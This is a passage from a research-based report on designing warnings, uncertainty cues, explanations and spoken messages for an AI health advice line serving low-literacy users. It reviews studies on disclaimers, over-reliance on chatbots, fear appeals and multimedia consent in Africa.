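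This evidence favours warnings that name a specific weakness, but it is thin. None of the studies compared a risky topic with a safer one, so we don't know whether people examine an answer more closely because it concerns medicine. Few directly measured whether people doubted or checked the answers, and studies of real advisers in everyday use are rare.

A warning about the AI's errors also doesn't cover failures in the exchange between the person and the program. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, telling the mother to describe the child's breathing may matter as much as telling her that the program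 can be wrong.

A disclaimer may also fail to protect an organisation legally. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation's marketing can undo its warning. If the charity's posters promise "trusted advice, day and night", a mother has good reason to ignore a small notice about mistakes.

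### Longer warnings about health risks

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether much more detailed warnings would work better. They recruited 500 US adults through Prolific. A baseline group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly and gave an example of a health conversation with a potentially inappropriate AI reply.

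The set had four versions. The risks were either general or specific to health, and they appeared either alone or after further cards on how models work, including how they generate text from probabilities. All 500 participants then viewed the same five conversations, about pre-diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about trust.

Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had seen cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general cards. Adding an explanation of the mechanism made no clear difference, which somewhat supports leaving "likely next words" out of the mother's five messages.

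The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use AI for health questions. Confidence averaged 3.97 in the baseline group and 3.85 with cards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many people wrote in their comments that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

The results also varied with AI literacy. In the baseline group, people who knew less about language models trusted them more and felt surer about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust more among these people than among those who knew more, but raised confidence only among those who knew more, perhaps because turning a list of risks into a decision takes some prior knowledge.

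It is debatable whether the lost confidence counts as a failure, since people who were wrongly sure of themselves should become less sure. But the question measured only how certain people felt, and nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject an answer known to be wrong. Some of the lost trust may therefore have been the start of relying too little on the system.

The literacy finding is also less solid than it appears, because the literacy test had only two multiple-choice questions. One was about what a language model is. The other was about how to treat the information it provides, and the correct answer was to cross-check it because it is not necessarily more trustworthy than the internet. People who trust AI heavily will tend to get that question wrong, so the test partly measures trust itself. Zhou and colleagues also ran ten exploratory statistical tests of this kind, so the result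 for trust could easily be due to chance, though the result for confidence is stronger.

The participants' experience was very different from the mother's. At least 275 of the 500 had a bachelor's degree or higher, and most used language models often. Zhou and colleagues took the cards' wording from academic lists of risks and acknowledge that people without a technical background may find it hard to understand. Even in this sample, some people misread the examples. One concluded from a card about privacy that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records, and others dismissed the examples because their own chatbot gave better answers.

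The effect also depended on what people wanted from AI. The cards made them less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They didn't change preferences for companionship, the only task for which every group preferred the chatbot. A mother who sends a message at night partly for comfort may not think a warning about medical errors applies to her.

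### Short safety cues for older adults

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested a much shorter warning on people with less experience. They recruited 200 adults aged 60 or over in mainland China through community sites, clinic waiting areas and WeChat groups. Nearly half had no more than a middle-school education, about 60% had never used an AI chat tool, and a third completed the survey with help from a relative or an interviewer.

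Each participant looked at screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a service or travel decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness. Half saw only the answers. The other half saw the same answers with a row of labels, such as "authoritative source A", and a short panel underneath. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, and advised them to check authoritative sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

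| Outcome | Answer alone | With safety cues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to check the answer (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened optional source information | 27% | 42% |

The intention to check rose by about half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a moderate effect. That rise and the small drop in perceived trustworthiness were statistically significant, but the other two differences were not. The cues did not make the answers harder to understand, with both groups getting about 6.3 of 8 comprehension questions right. The effect was about the same regardless of people's self-rated digital literacy, though a sample of 200 could have missed a sizeable difference.

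The main weakness is that people reported what they would do, moments after a panel had advised them to do it, so some may have given the expected answer. The only behaviour Yu and colleagues recorded was tapping to see more about sources, which is much easier than finding a pharmacist. All the chatbot's answers were cautious and contained no false information, so any extra doubt the cues created was about sound advice. The labels and the panel always appeared together, so the effect could have come from either. The labels also referred to no real source, which a deployer should not copy.

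### Why a threat needs a response beside it

The short panel in China included an action for users to take, while the risk cards mostly described dangers. We can't tell whether the action mattered, because the two experiments differed in too many other ways, but research on health campaigns suggests it could.

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain how people respond to warnings. According to the model, a person first judges how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores it. If it worries her, she considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). When both seem high, she acts to control the danger, for example by asking a health worker about a medicine dose. When either seems low, she controls her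 fear instead, perhaps by putting the warning out of her mind, deciding that it is exaggerated or resenting whoever gave it.

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have tested parts of this account. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that behaviour changed most when a message combined a strong threat with strong assurance that people could deal with it (efficacy), and that threats can also lead to avoidance and resistance. *Threatening communication*, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour. Only six qualified, but they also suggested that the effect of a threat depends on efficacy.

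A more recent analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), covered 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Threatening messages had more influence when they included information that the recommended action works. Information that people were able to carry it out made no difference, although the model treats both as necessary. People's actual ability to act may still matter. The mother's clinic is two hours away, so assuring her that checking a dose is easy doesn't help her check it, but a pharmacist's phone number gives her a way to do so.

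Researchers still disagree about how badly a frightening message fails when it doesn't tell people how to respond. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages generally worked, and worked better with advice on how to respond. A warning without that advice may therefore be weaker on average but not harmful. However, much of this research covers topics such as vaccination and sun protection, where the right action is well defined. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a warning about smoking implies quitting. A warning about a chatbot doesn't imply such a clear action, since the same chatbot may be useful for the next question.

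The usual advice in health disclaimers is to consult a doctor. According to a survey cited in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, people without regular access to primary care are particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice, so this instruction reaches many of the people least able to follow it. A user may believe that a doctor would catch the chatbot's error and still be unable to see one that night.

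Checking online is no easier for her. People in the survey by Kelley and colleagues often compared an AI answer with search results or other websites, but that requires reading several pages and deciding which to believe. Asking a second chatbot takes less skill, but it may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

The deployer therefore has to find, or sometimes create, an action that its users can take. It might pay a pharmacist to answer calls, or arrange for the village health worker to listen to replies on her rounds. When nobody is available, the mother needs a rule she can follow without checking, such as not starting a new medicine on the line's advice alone. A clinician should decide where the rule applies, because waiting can also do harm. A child with diarrhoea, for example, may need oral rehydration salts straight away. If no safe action exists for some kind of question,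 a warning won't solve the problem, and the line should probably not answer such questions.

### Rewriting a generic disclaimer

Suppose the charity starts with "AI can make mistakes. Check important info." Its clinicians have tested the line and found that doses are its most dangerous weak spot, and a pharmacist has agreed to take calls. The spoken warning, written in Hindi, might then be:

> This computer sometimes gives the wrong amount of medicine. Before you give a new medicine it suggests, ring the pharmacist on this number. If nobody answers, wait. If your child breathes fast, cannot drink or will not wake, go to the clinic now.

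The first sentence names the error and the task. The second gives an action that should catch the error and requires only a phone. "If nobody answers, wait" covers the evenings when that action fails, and the clinicians would have to exempt rehydration salts from that instruction. The last sentence repeats the danger signs from the charity's original five messages. The word "new" is there so that she doesn't stop an antibiotic the clinic has already prescribed.

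No trial has tested this warning, and it could fail. A frightened mother may miss the word "new" and stop the antibiotic anyway, or spend a day's wages taking a child with a mild cold to the clinic. Another mother might avoid the line and ask a shopkeeper, who gives no warning and may know less. The charity's records would then show fewer questions about doses, which it could mistake for success.

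Warning users about one kind of error can also make them assume that everything else is safe. If an AI health advice line is poor at judging rashes as well as medicines, a mother who has been warned only about medicines may trust its advice on a rash.

The mother will probably also get used to the warning. By the tenth message, she will know how the recording begins and may put the phone down until it ends. We know little about how quickly this happens with AI warnings, because Zhou and colleagues showed their cards only once and Yu and colleagues could not test long-term use. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports hints that people tune out AI disclaimers, and that some take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. But the study had only 52 participants, most of them highly educated, and its measure is doubtful, because participants who saw no disclaimer still rated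 the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5.

Playing the warning only at first use would reduce repetition, but the next person to use a shared phone might never hear it. Playing the part about medicines only with replies that mention a medicine would reduce repetition without that drawback.

The pharmacist's hours could matter more than any of this. If the shop closes at eight and mothers ask about coughs mostly at night, those who follow the warning will call a phone that nobody answers. The charity would have to pay for a night service or stop the line from suggesting doses after eight.

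## Showing doubt inside an answer

The charity's warning about medicines plays with every reply that mentions one, so it doesn't help a mother tell which doses are more likely to be wrong. A signal inside the answer could help her more if it appeared mostly in wrong answers. It might be a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a percentage, a coloured word, a link to a source or an explanation she can examine.

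### Counting good and bad decisions

Suppose the line answers 100 questions and gets 80 right (all numbers here are invented). Without any signal, a user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. After a blanket warning, she accepts 56 right and 11 wrong. With a signal that tracks errors, she accepts 74 right and 8 wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
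|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 76 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Blanket warning | 56 | 11 | 9 | 65 |
| Signal that tracks errors | 74 | 8 | 12 | 86 |

A user's correct decisions are the right answers she accepts plus the wrong ones she rejects. This assumes that she reaches the right decision after rejecting a wrong answer but not after rejecting a right one.

The blanket warning stopped her from accepting 5 wrong answers but led her to reject 20 more right ones. When a system is usually right and a user can't tell which answers to doubt, most of the answers she rejects will be right, so lowering her trust can leave her worse off.

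How much worse depends on what she does instead. The blanket warning made her reject 25 more answers, 20 right and 5 wrong. That is the same mix as in the full hundred, so her choices were no better than rejecting answers at random. Suppose we drop the assumption and she takes every rejected question to somebody else and follows that person's advice. The warning then helps only if that person is right more than 80% of the time, which may well be true of a pharmacist but may not be true of a shopkeeper. The signal that tracks errors made her reject 10 more answers, 8 of them wrong, so it would help even if her adviser were right only slightly more than 20% of the time.

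Under the original assumption, the blanket warning would still be worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as ignoring a right one. That is plausible for doses of a dangerous drug, but much less so for advice about fluids.

Published scores can hide this trade-off. The 400-person experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice they follow, so a higher ratio counts as better. In the invented example, the ratio is 1.19 with no signal (95% divided by 80%) and 1.27 after the blanket warning (70% divided by 55%). The warning raises the score even though it leads to 15 fewer correct decisions.

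### Doubt in words and numbers

A system needs some estimate of its own doubt before it can express any. Developers can get one from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or by putting the same question to the model several times and checking whether the answers agree. They can also ask the model how sure it is. These estimates are imperfect, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models cannot reliably express uncertainty.

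A model's probabilities often contain more information about likely errors than users receive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with people's estimates of whether those answers were right. They measured calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy. If someone is 90% confident in a set of answers and only 70% are right, the gap is 20 points. This gap was much smaller for the models than for people who had read the models' standard explanations. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, and the models were also overconfident, but less so.

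The mother has the same problem, because she can't tell from a steady voice saying "5 ml" that the program gave "5" a probability of only 60%.

An obvious remedy is to put the doubt into words. Sunnie Kim and others tested this on medical questions in 2024. According to *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they found that expressing doubt in the first person can make people rely on a model less. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) adds that people's reactions depended heavily on the exact wording.

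*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people's reliance on an answer depended heavily on its opening words. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Few English speakers could say whether "pretty sure" or "fairly sure" is stronger, yet the two were 16 points apart. Some of that difference may be chance, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. People treated "I'm not sure" more like a refusal to answer than a degree of doubt. If a health line used it whenever a well-calibrated model's confidence fell to 60%, users would disregard nearly all of those answers, including the 60% that were right. Deployers also can't assume that these percentages will hold when the phrases are translated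 into Hindi.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight US chatbot users aged 16 to 29, all of whom used AI every week or every day. Most preferred percentages, which look more exact, to labels such as "high confidence", but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source it cited. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

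Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had no signal, while others showed a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence about whether the sources agreed.

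The signals made little difference. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected their trust, which rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. Trust also fell further, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence signal. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious signals may be safer than confident ones. That is true for protecting the chatbot's reputation, but a signal that exaggerates doubt on every answer is effectively a blanket warning.

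The experiment showed high and low confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so the confidence level could not have helped anyone judge which answers were right. It also recorded people's opinions of a screenshot, not what they would do with a pill. Still, participants rated right answers only 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones, which shows how little people can tell them apart without help.

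### Explanations and sources

Giving reasons for an answer might help people who can't judge it on their own. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 308 US adults. Participants answered hard yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an invented system called Theta. The researchers fixed its answers so that half were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

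Each question had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer always led to the right one. The last two columns below therefore use the same calculation as the invented example, first at Theta's accuracy and then for a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions, half of answers right | Correct decisions, 80% right |
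|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 22% | 45% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 48% | 66% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 53% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 23% | 52% | 69% |

An explanation made people accept more answers of either kind. It persuaded them, in other words, without helping them tell right from wrong. Sources were better in this respect, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. (Participants rejected so few wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

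Explanations look much better in the 80% column, because any feature that raises acceptance helps when most answers are right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sources alone could be the worse choice for a system far more accurate than its users. The column is only a projection, though, and people might treat a more accurate system differently. It also doesn't account for how serious each error is. With an explanation and no sources, people caught only 17% of the wrong answers, which would be alarming if one of those answers gave a medicine dose.

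Some explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts only about half the continent's people in Brazil. Noticing that contradiction takes some arithmetic. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. However, only three explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers found them by chance and did not assign them at random. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

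A more basic problem is that most people don't open the sources. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people did click, they rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't. Careful people may click more, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Even after clicking, people accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, only one of 21 people noticed an error that contradicted a source attached to the answer.

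Users may also mistake an explanation for an account of how the model reached its answer. Theta's explanations only gave reasons why an answer might be true. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, thought its reasons at least partly reflected how it had reached the answer. A mother who hears "because she is three and weighs 14 kilos" may likewise assume that the program calculated the dose from the weight, when it may have produced both the dose and the reason by adding one likely word after another.

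### Signals that make users do some of the work

Highlighting shows the user which part of an answer needs checking. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. One group saw words in red if the model had given them a low probability, and in pink if the probability was somewhat higher. Another received an indirect answer, which argued for an option without naming it. A third saw the short disclaimer that improved how participants relied on the advice for the logic questions.

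The table shows what people did on those logic questions when their first answer differed from the advice. The researchers made about half of the advice wrong, and the last column again projects the results for a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Good choices, half of advice right | Good choices, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
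| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Indirect answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlights and indirect answers both made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, although those increases could be due to chance. This was a reasonable trade-off when half the advice was wrong. If 80% of the advice were right, both would leave people slightly worse off than advice alone. So a signal that helps people in a laboratory, where researchers plant many errors, may do harm in a product that makes few.

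Highlighting low-probability words doesn't always point users to doubtful claims. The model may have had several ways to say the same thing, such as "give", "use" and "take", so each had a lower probability and the one it picked is highlighted in red. Participants who saw highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it without them.

Indirect answers had a clearer drawback when participants estimated how many beans were in a jar. The model set out its calculation but left the last step to them. People followed 67% of helpful advice, compared with 91% when the answer was direct, counting any move towards the advice as following it. They also took much longer. Some probably ignored the advice to avoid doing the sum. If a health line gave a frightened mother the dose per kilo and left her to multiply, she might also ignore the advice, or get the sum wrong.

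Clarifying questions also require input from the user, but they can make her less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 English-speaking members of an online panel everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Two-thirds of the plans it then produced broke one of the stated requirements.

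Participants who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% among those who were asked none. They also accepted more of the sound plans (76% compared with 61%) and spent less time reviewing each plan (55 seconds compared with 81). They felt the assistant understood them better but did not report trusting it more. Rejecting a sound plan was not always a mistake, because participants could also ask for changes to suit their taste.

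People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of plans with a fault close to something it had asked about, and 43% of plans with a fault elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock personally, respect that wish, and then recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Once one point about installation was settled, people seemed to assume that the rest was too.

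The charity still has to ask its questions, because the line needs the child's age and a description of her breathing. But once the mother has said her daughter is three, she will probably assume the dose is right for a three-year-old. Zheng and colleagues recommend that systems check their output more strictly on the subjects they have asked about, which for this line means doses.

### Which signals work for people who read little

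Nearly all of these participants could read comfortably and spent a lot of time online. A percentage is of little use to someone who isn't used to percentages, and she may also not know what it measures. Coloured words help only if she has a screen, can read and has been told what the colours mean. A link helps only if she can open it, read a page that may be in English, find the relevant passage and judge whether it agrees with the answer.

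Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues studied users much more like the mother. They showed community health workers in rural India a prototype app that predicted jaundice in newborns and gave simple explanations of its predictions. The workers struggled to understand the explanations but still wanted the app to include them, partly because they expected explanations to make patients trust both the app and the workers more. If explanations have the effect that Kim and colleagues found, the workers would gain confidence in the app without being able to catch its mistakes. A deployer also shouldn't take users' requests for explanations as evidence that they understand them.

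Health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information, may also affect whether people check sources. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, had 57 people search for health information with one of two chatbot characters, which differed in warmth and formality. The character affected how often people used the source pages, and its effect on checking varied with their health literacy. The sample is too small to base a design on. Degachi and colleagues also cite research in which people with lower health literacy trusted blogs and social media more and used medical websites less, so these people, who most need to check, may benefit least from a link to a medical website.

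A voice message can't include a link. It can only name a source, with a phrase such as "according to the health ministry", which sounds like evidence but gives the listener nothing to examine. Text chatbots also appeal to authority without giving a link. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 real exchanges in English and found that 31.9% of answers making a claim or recommendation appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The records may leave out some links that users saw on screen, so the true gap is probably smaller. The charity should leave appeals to authority out of its voice messages unless the mother can check them, for example by asking the health worker to look in her printed guidelines.

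Listeners may also judge a spoken explanation by its tone. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults storyboards in which a voice assistant explained its reminders and emergency alerts to a man living at home. Participants rated the explanations more favourably when the assistant spoke in a warm, agreeable style, whichever kind of evidence it cited. The study measured impressions, not reliance, but a warm style is not evidence that the information, such as a medication dose, is correct.

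Users are most likely to understand doubt when it is spoken in plain words, because they don't have to read, do arithmetic or turn to a second page. The system should also tell them what to do next. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people, recruited from two universities, worked with them. Some of those who over-relied on the chatbot most hesitated over a false answer and asked the chatbot about it, but then accepted it anyway. A mother who hears "I'm not sure" and asks the line "Are you sure?" is likewise checking the answer with the same program that gave it.

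Two levels are probably enough for the charity: an ordinary answer, and one with a fixed sentence such as "I may have this amount wrong, so do not give it until the pharmacist says yes." More levels would rely on distinctions like "pretty sure" versus "fairly sure". Nobody has tested this sentence, and like "I'm not sure", it could lead mothers to reject nearly every answer that includes it. That would be tolerable only if most of those answers are wrong or the pharmacist answers the phone.

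### Checking that the signal is accurate

A signal can help users only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In the invented example, the good signal led the user to reject 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, and she made 86 correct decisions. Suppose the charity tested the signal in English, where it works that well, and then launched it in Hindi, where it marks 18 answers at random. On average, about 14 of those would be right. A user who rejected all 18 would make about 69 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 she made with no signal. A fifth of the unmarked answers would be false, so she would also be wrong to trust them more.

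The signal could easily fail to flag a wrong answer. The trials of wording, percentages, highlights and sources all used English, so they don't show how well a model's probabilities track its errors in Hindi, let alone in a district's dialect. A model may have seen little text about a local medicine and still give one wrong dose a high probability, because that dose is common for other drugs. Asking it the same question five times won't reveal the error if it gives the same wrong dose each time.

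The charity therefore has to test the signal on its own users' questions. Clinicians could grade the line's answers to several hundred questions from mothers in the district, without knowing which answers the signal had marked. The charity would count the errors among marked and unmarked answers separately for doses, danger signs and general advice. A signal might work well for general advice but fail on doses, and a combined figure would not show this.

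Taking an answer marked as doubtful to someone else is worthwhile only if that person is right more often than the marked answers are. If a third of the marked doses are correct and the pharmacist is right 95% of the time, calling the pharmacist is clearly worthwhile. If the mother can reach only a shopkeeper who is right a quarter of the time, she would do better to ignore the mark, and the charity should not send her to the shopkeeper.

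The test also has to start from voice recordings. If the charity types the questions in, it will miss the cases where the program transcribes the name of a medicine incorrectly. The signal may well not trigger in those cases, because the language model has received a clear question about the wrong drug.

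## Using speech, pictures and people to explain

So far the charity has recorded its explanations as short sentences. It could also film them, draw them on a chart for the clinic wall, or ask the village health worker to explain the line at a meeting. Medical researchers face a similar choice when they ask people who read little to join a trial, and several teams have compared the options.

### How much people usually take in

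*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of what participants, or the parents of child participants, knew about a clinical trial. People understood their freedom to withdraw best, at 75.8%, and randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, least, at 52.1%. About two thirds understood the risks and side effects, but when studies asked people to name a risk, only 54.9% could. These figures had not risen over 30 years. They describe ordinary practice, because Tam and colleagues left out studies that tested improved methods.

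A deployer should therefore expect a quarter to a half of users to miss any given message, even after a formal explanation. Among people with little schooling, the share could be much higher. Only about a fifth of the groups in the analysis came from low-income countries, and an average doesn't show how widely understanding varies within a country. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

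The Malian figures appear in a more recent review, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), *The reality of informed consent*, but 12 of its 14 studies came out before Tam and colleagues finished their search in October 2013. The review concludes that only a small minority of participants understood matters such as randomisation, but the results it lists for randomisation range from 10% to 96%.

### A film in the Gambia

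The most encouraging result comes from *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015). The participants were 311 adults eligible for a malaria treatment trial, more than three quarters of whom had no formal education. The local languages have no standard written form, so staff normally explain a trial by interpreting an English information sheet aloud. Half of the participants, chosen at random, heard this explanation from trained native speakers. The rest watched a film in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof on a laptop in a quiet room. In the film, members of the trial team acted out what would happen, and animations showed side effects that could not be acted out, such as headaches and dark urine.

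Participants then answered 26 questions in their own language. The median score was 64% after the film and 40% after the standard explanation, and the film group stayed ahead at all four weekly follow-ups. Afolabi and colleagues estimated that a typical participant's score would halve after 67.0 days with the film and 40.6 days without it, but both figures are projections because follow-up stopped at 28 days. The exact size of the initial gap is also doubtful, because the paper gives medians of 68% for men and 67% for women who saw the film, and the overall median cannot be lower than both. The film group was well ahead whichever figures are correct.

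The film lasted 19.4 minutes, compared with 30 to 35 minutes for the spoken explanation. The film didn't free the staff for other work, because the question-and-answer sessions that followed took another 32 minutes on average.

Five weeks after the explanation, 42 of the 60 film viewers who joined focus groups said it was clear and easy to understand. One viewer liked the pictures but preferred talking face to face because it was easy to ask about anything unclear. Another found the Fula narrator repetitive and boring. The viewers could often name the drugs' side effects, while most people who had heard the standard explanation could not describe the risks. One man compared one side effect, dark urine, to *wonjo*, a dark red hibiscus drink that everyone there knows.

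### A talk on Pemba and a flip chart in Uganda

Pictures and acting achieved much less on Pemba, an island in Tanzania. Palmeirim, Mohammed and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of two communication tools, slideshow and theater, to improve participants’ understanding*, studied 604 parents and guardians of children eligible for a trial of worming tablets. Every child had taken home a consent form in Swahili. One group of parents and guardians answered questions after receiving only that form. Others first attended a talk at the school, a talk with slides, or a talk followed by a play performed by secondary-school pupils.

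Caregivers who had only the form answered an average of 4.41 of ten questions correctly, and those who had heard the talk answered 6.83. Slides and theatre added no measurable improvement. The data rule out a gain of more than about a third of a point from the slides, but the play could have added up to 0.8.

The benefit of the talk is less certain than it looks. The team interviewed the form-only group before the session began, and nobody had checked whether these caregivers had read the form or had someone read it to them. Four in ten of them could not read. Their score of 4.41 may be close to what people on Pemba would get with no explanation, especially since nearly everyone already knew that a drug can treat hookworm and that caregivers decide whether a child takes part. The trial shows that a talk works better than sending a form home, but not how it compares with a form that somebody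 reads aloud.

*Optimising informed consent for participants in a randomised controlled trial* (Ditai, Kanyago and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of explaining a trial to 30 pregnant women at their homes in eastern Uganda. In one week a researcher read the information sheet aloud, in the next she went through a flip chart of 21 pictures with captions, and in the last she played a video on a phone. About two days later, average scores were 77 out of 100 for reading aloud, 85 for the flip chart and 93 for the video. Each group had only nine to eleven women, so those differences could easily be due to chance, and the women had not been randomly assigned. Every woman got three of the five factual questions right, which left little room for any method to do better.

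The women's preferences were clearer. After seeing all three methods, 19 of the 30 liked the flip chart best. They said the pictures helped them follow, and one said she could interrupt the person turning the pages but had to wait until the end of the video. The video had few advantages of its own because it showed someone reading the sheet aloud like a newsreader.

### Why the film helped and the slides did not

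The film in the Gambia and the slides on Pemba were compared with different explanations, which may be why the results seem to conflict. In the Gambia, the film replaced an explanation that staff translated into the local language on the spot, some more skilfully than others. On Pemba, the slides and the play supplemented a standard Swahili talk that the same speaker gave every time. That talk alone had probably achieved most of what a good explanation could achieve there.

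The film's advantage may therefore come as much from its fixed, carefully checked wording as from its pictures. An audio recording of the same narration might have done nearly as well. Afolabi and colleagues did not test one, though the result would have been useful to anyone running a voice line.

The two teams also measured different things. The Pemba score counted only answers that caregivers gave without prompting, while the Gambian questionnaire included multiple-choice questions, which people can answer by recognising something they have seen. Gambian viewers sat alone with a field assistant, but caregivers on Pemba heard the talk as a group, and some who missed a point may not have wanted to ask about it in front of the others.

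Other research mostly supports the view that a film helps when it replaces a weak form of explanation. *The effectiveness of visual-based interventions on health literacy in health care* (Galmarini, Marciano and Schulz, 2024) found that videos beat written material by 0.65 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Their advantage over a conversation with a doctor was 0.36 and could have been due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a sizeable benefit. Only one of the 28 studies in the review took place in Africa. *Enhancing Informed Consent*, a conference abstract by Jamal, Samnani and colleagues (2026), pooled nine studies and found that video or computer-based consent improved patients' knowledge overall, but the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

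*Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (2025), by Mwaturura, Simms and colleagues, compared two ways of explaining a health survey to 921 people aged 18 to 24 in Zimbabwe. One group watched a film, and the other received an information sheet that a researcher usually read aloud. Both groups had a researcher there to answer questions, and both averaged 25.4 out of 30. Most of the test questions needed only a yes or no, so guessing would have raised both scores. The whole consent process took an average of 11.8 minutes with the film and 4.3 with the sheet.

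Video may not improve on text alone for people who read well. Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, gave 1,535 Americans an 11-page online text, and most of them also got a video of about 13 minutes with a doctor, a patient or an animation. Among those who agreed to join the study, the share who passed a short comprehension test was similar for every version, at 84 to 87%. All of them could read English and had a smartphone. *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent* also found no difference between video and text among young people, 85% of whom rated their own health literacy as high.

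A written notice is about the weakest explanation for the mother with the coughing child, so replacing it with clear speech should help a lot. Adding pictures to the speech will probably help less, so the charity should spend money on the wording before paying for a film.

### Messages that fail in every medium

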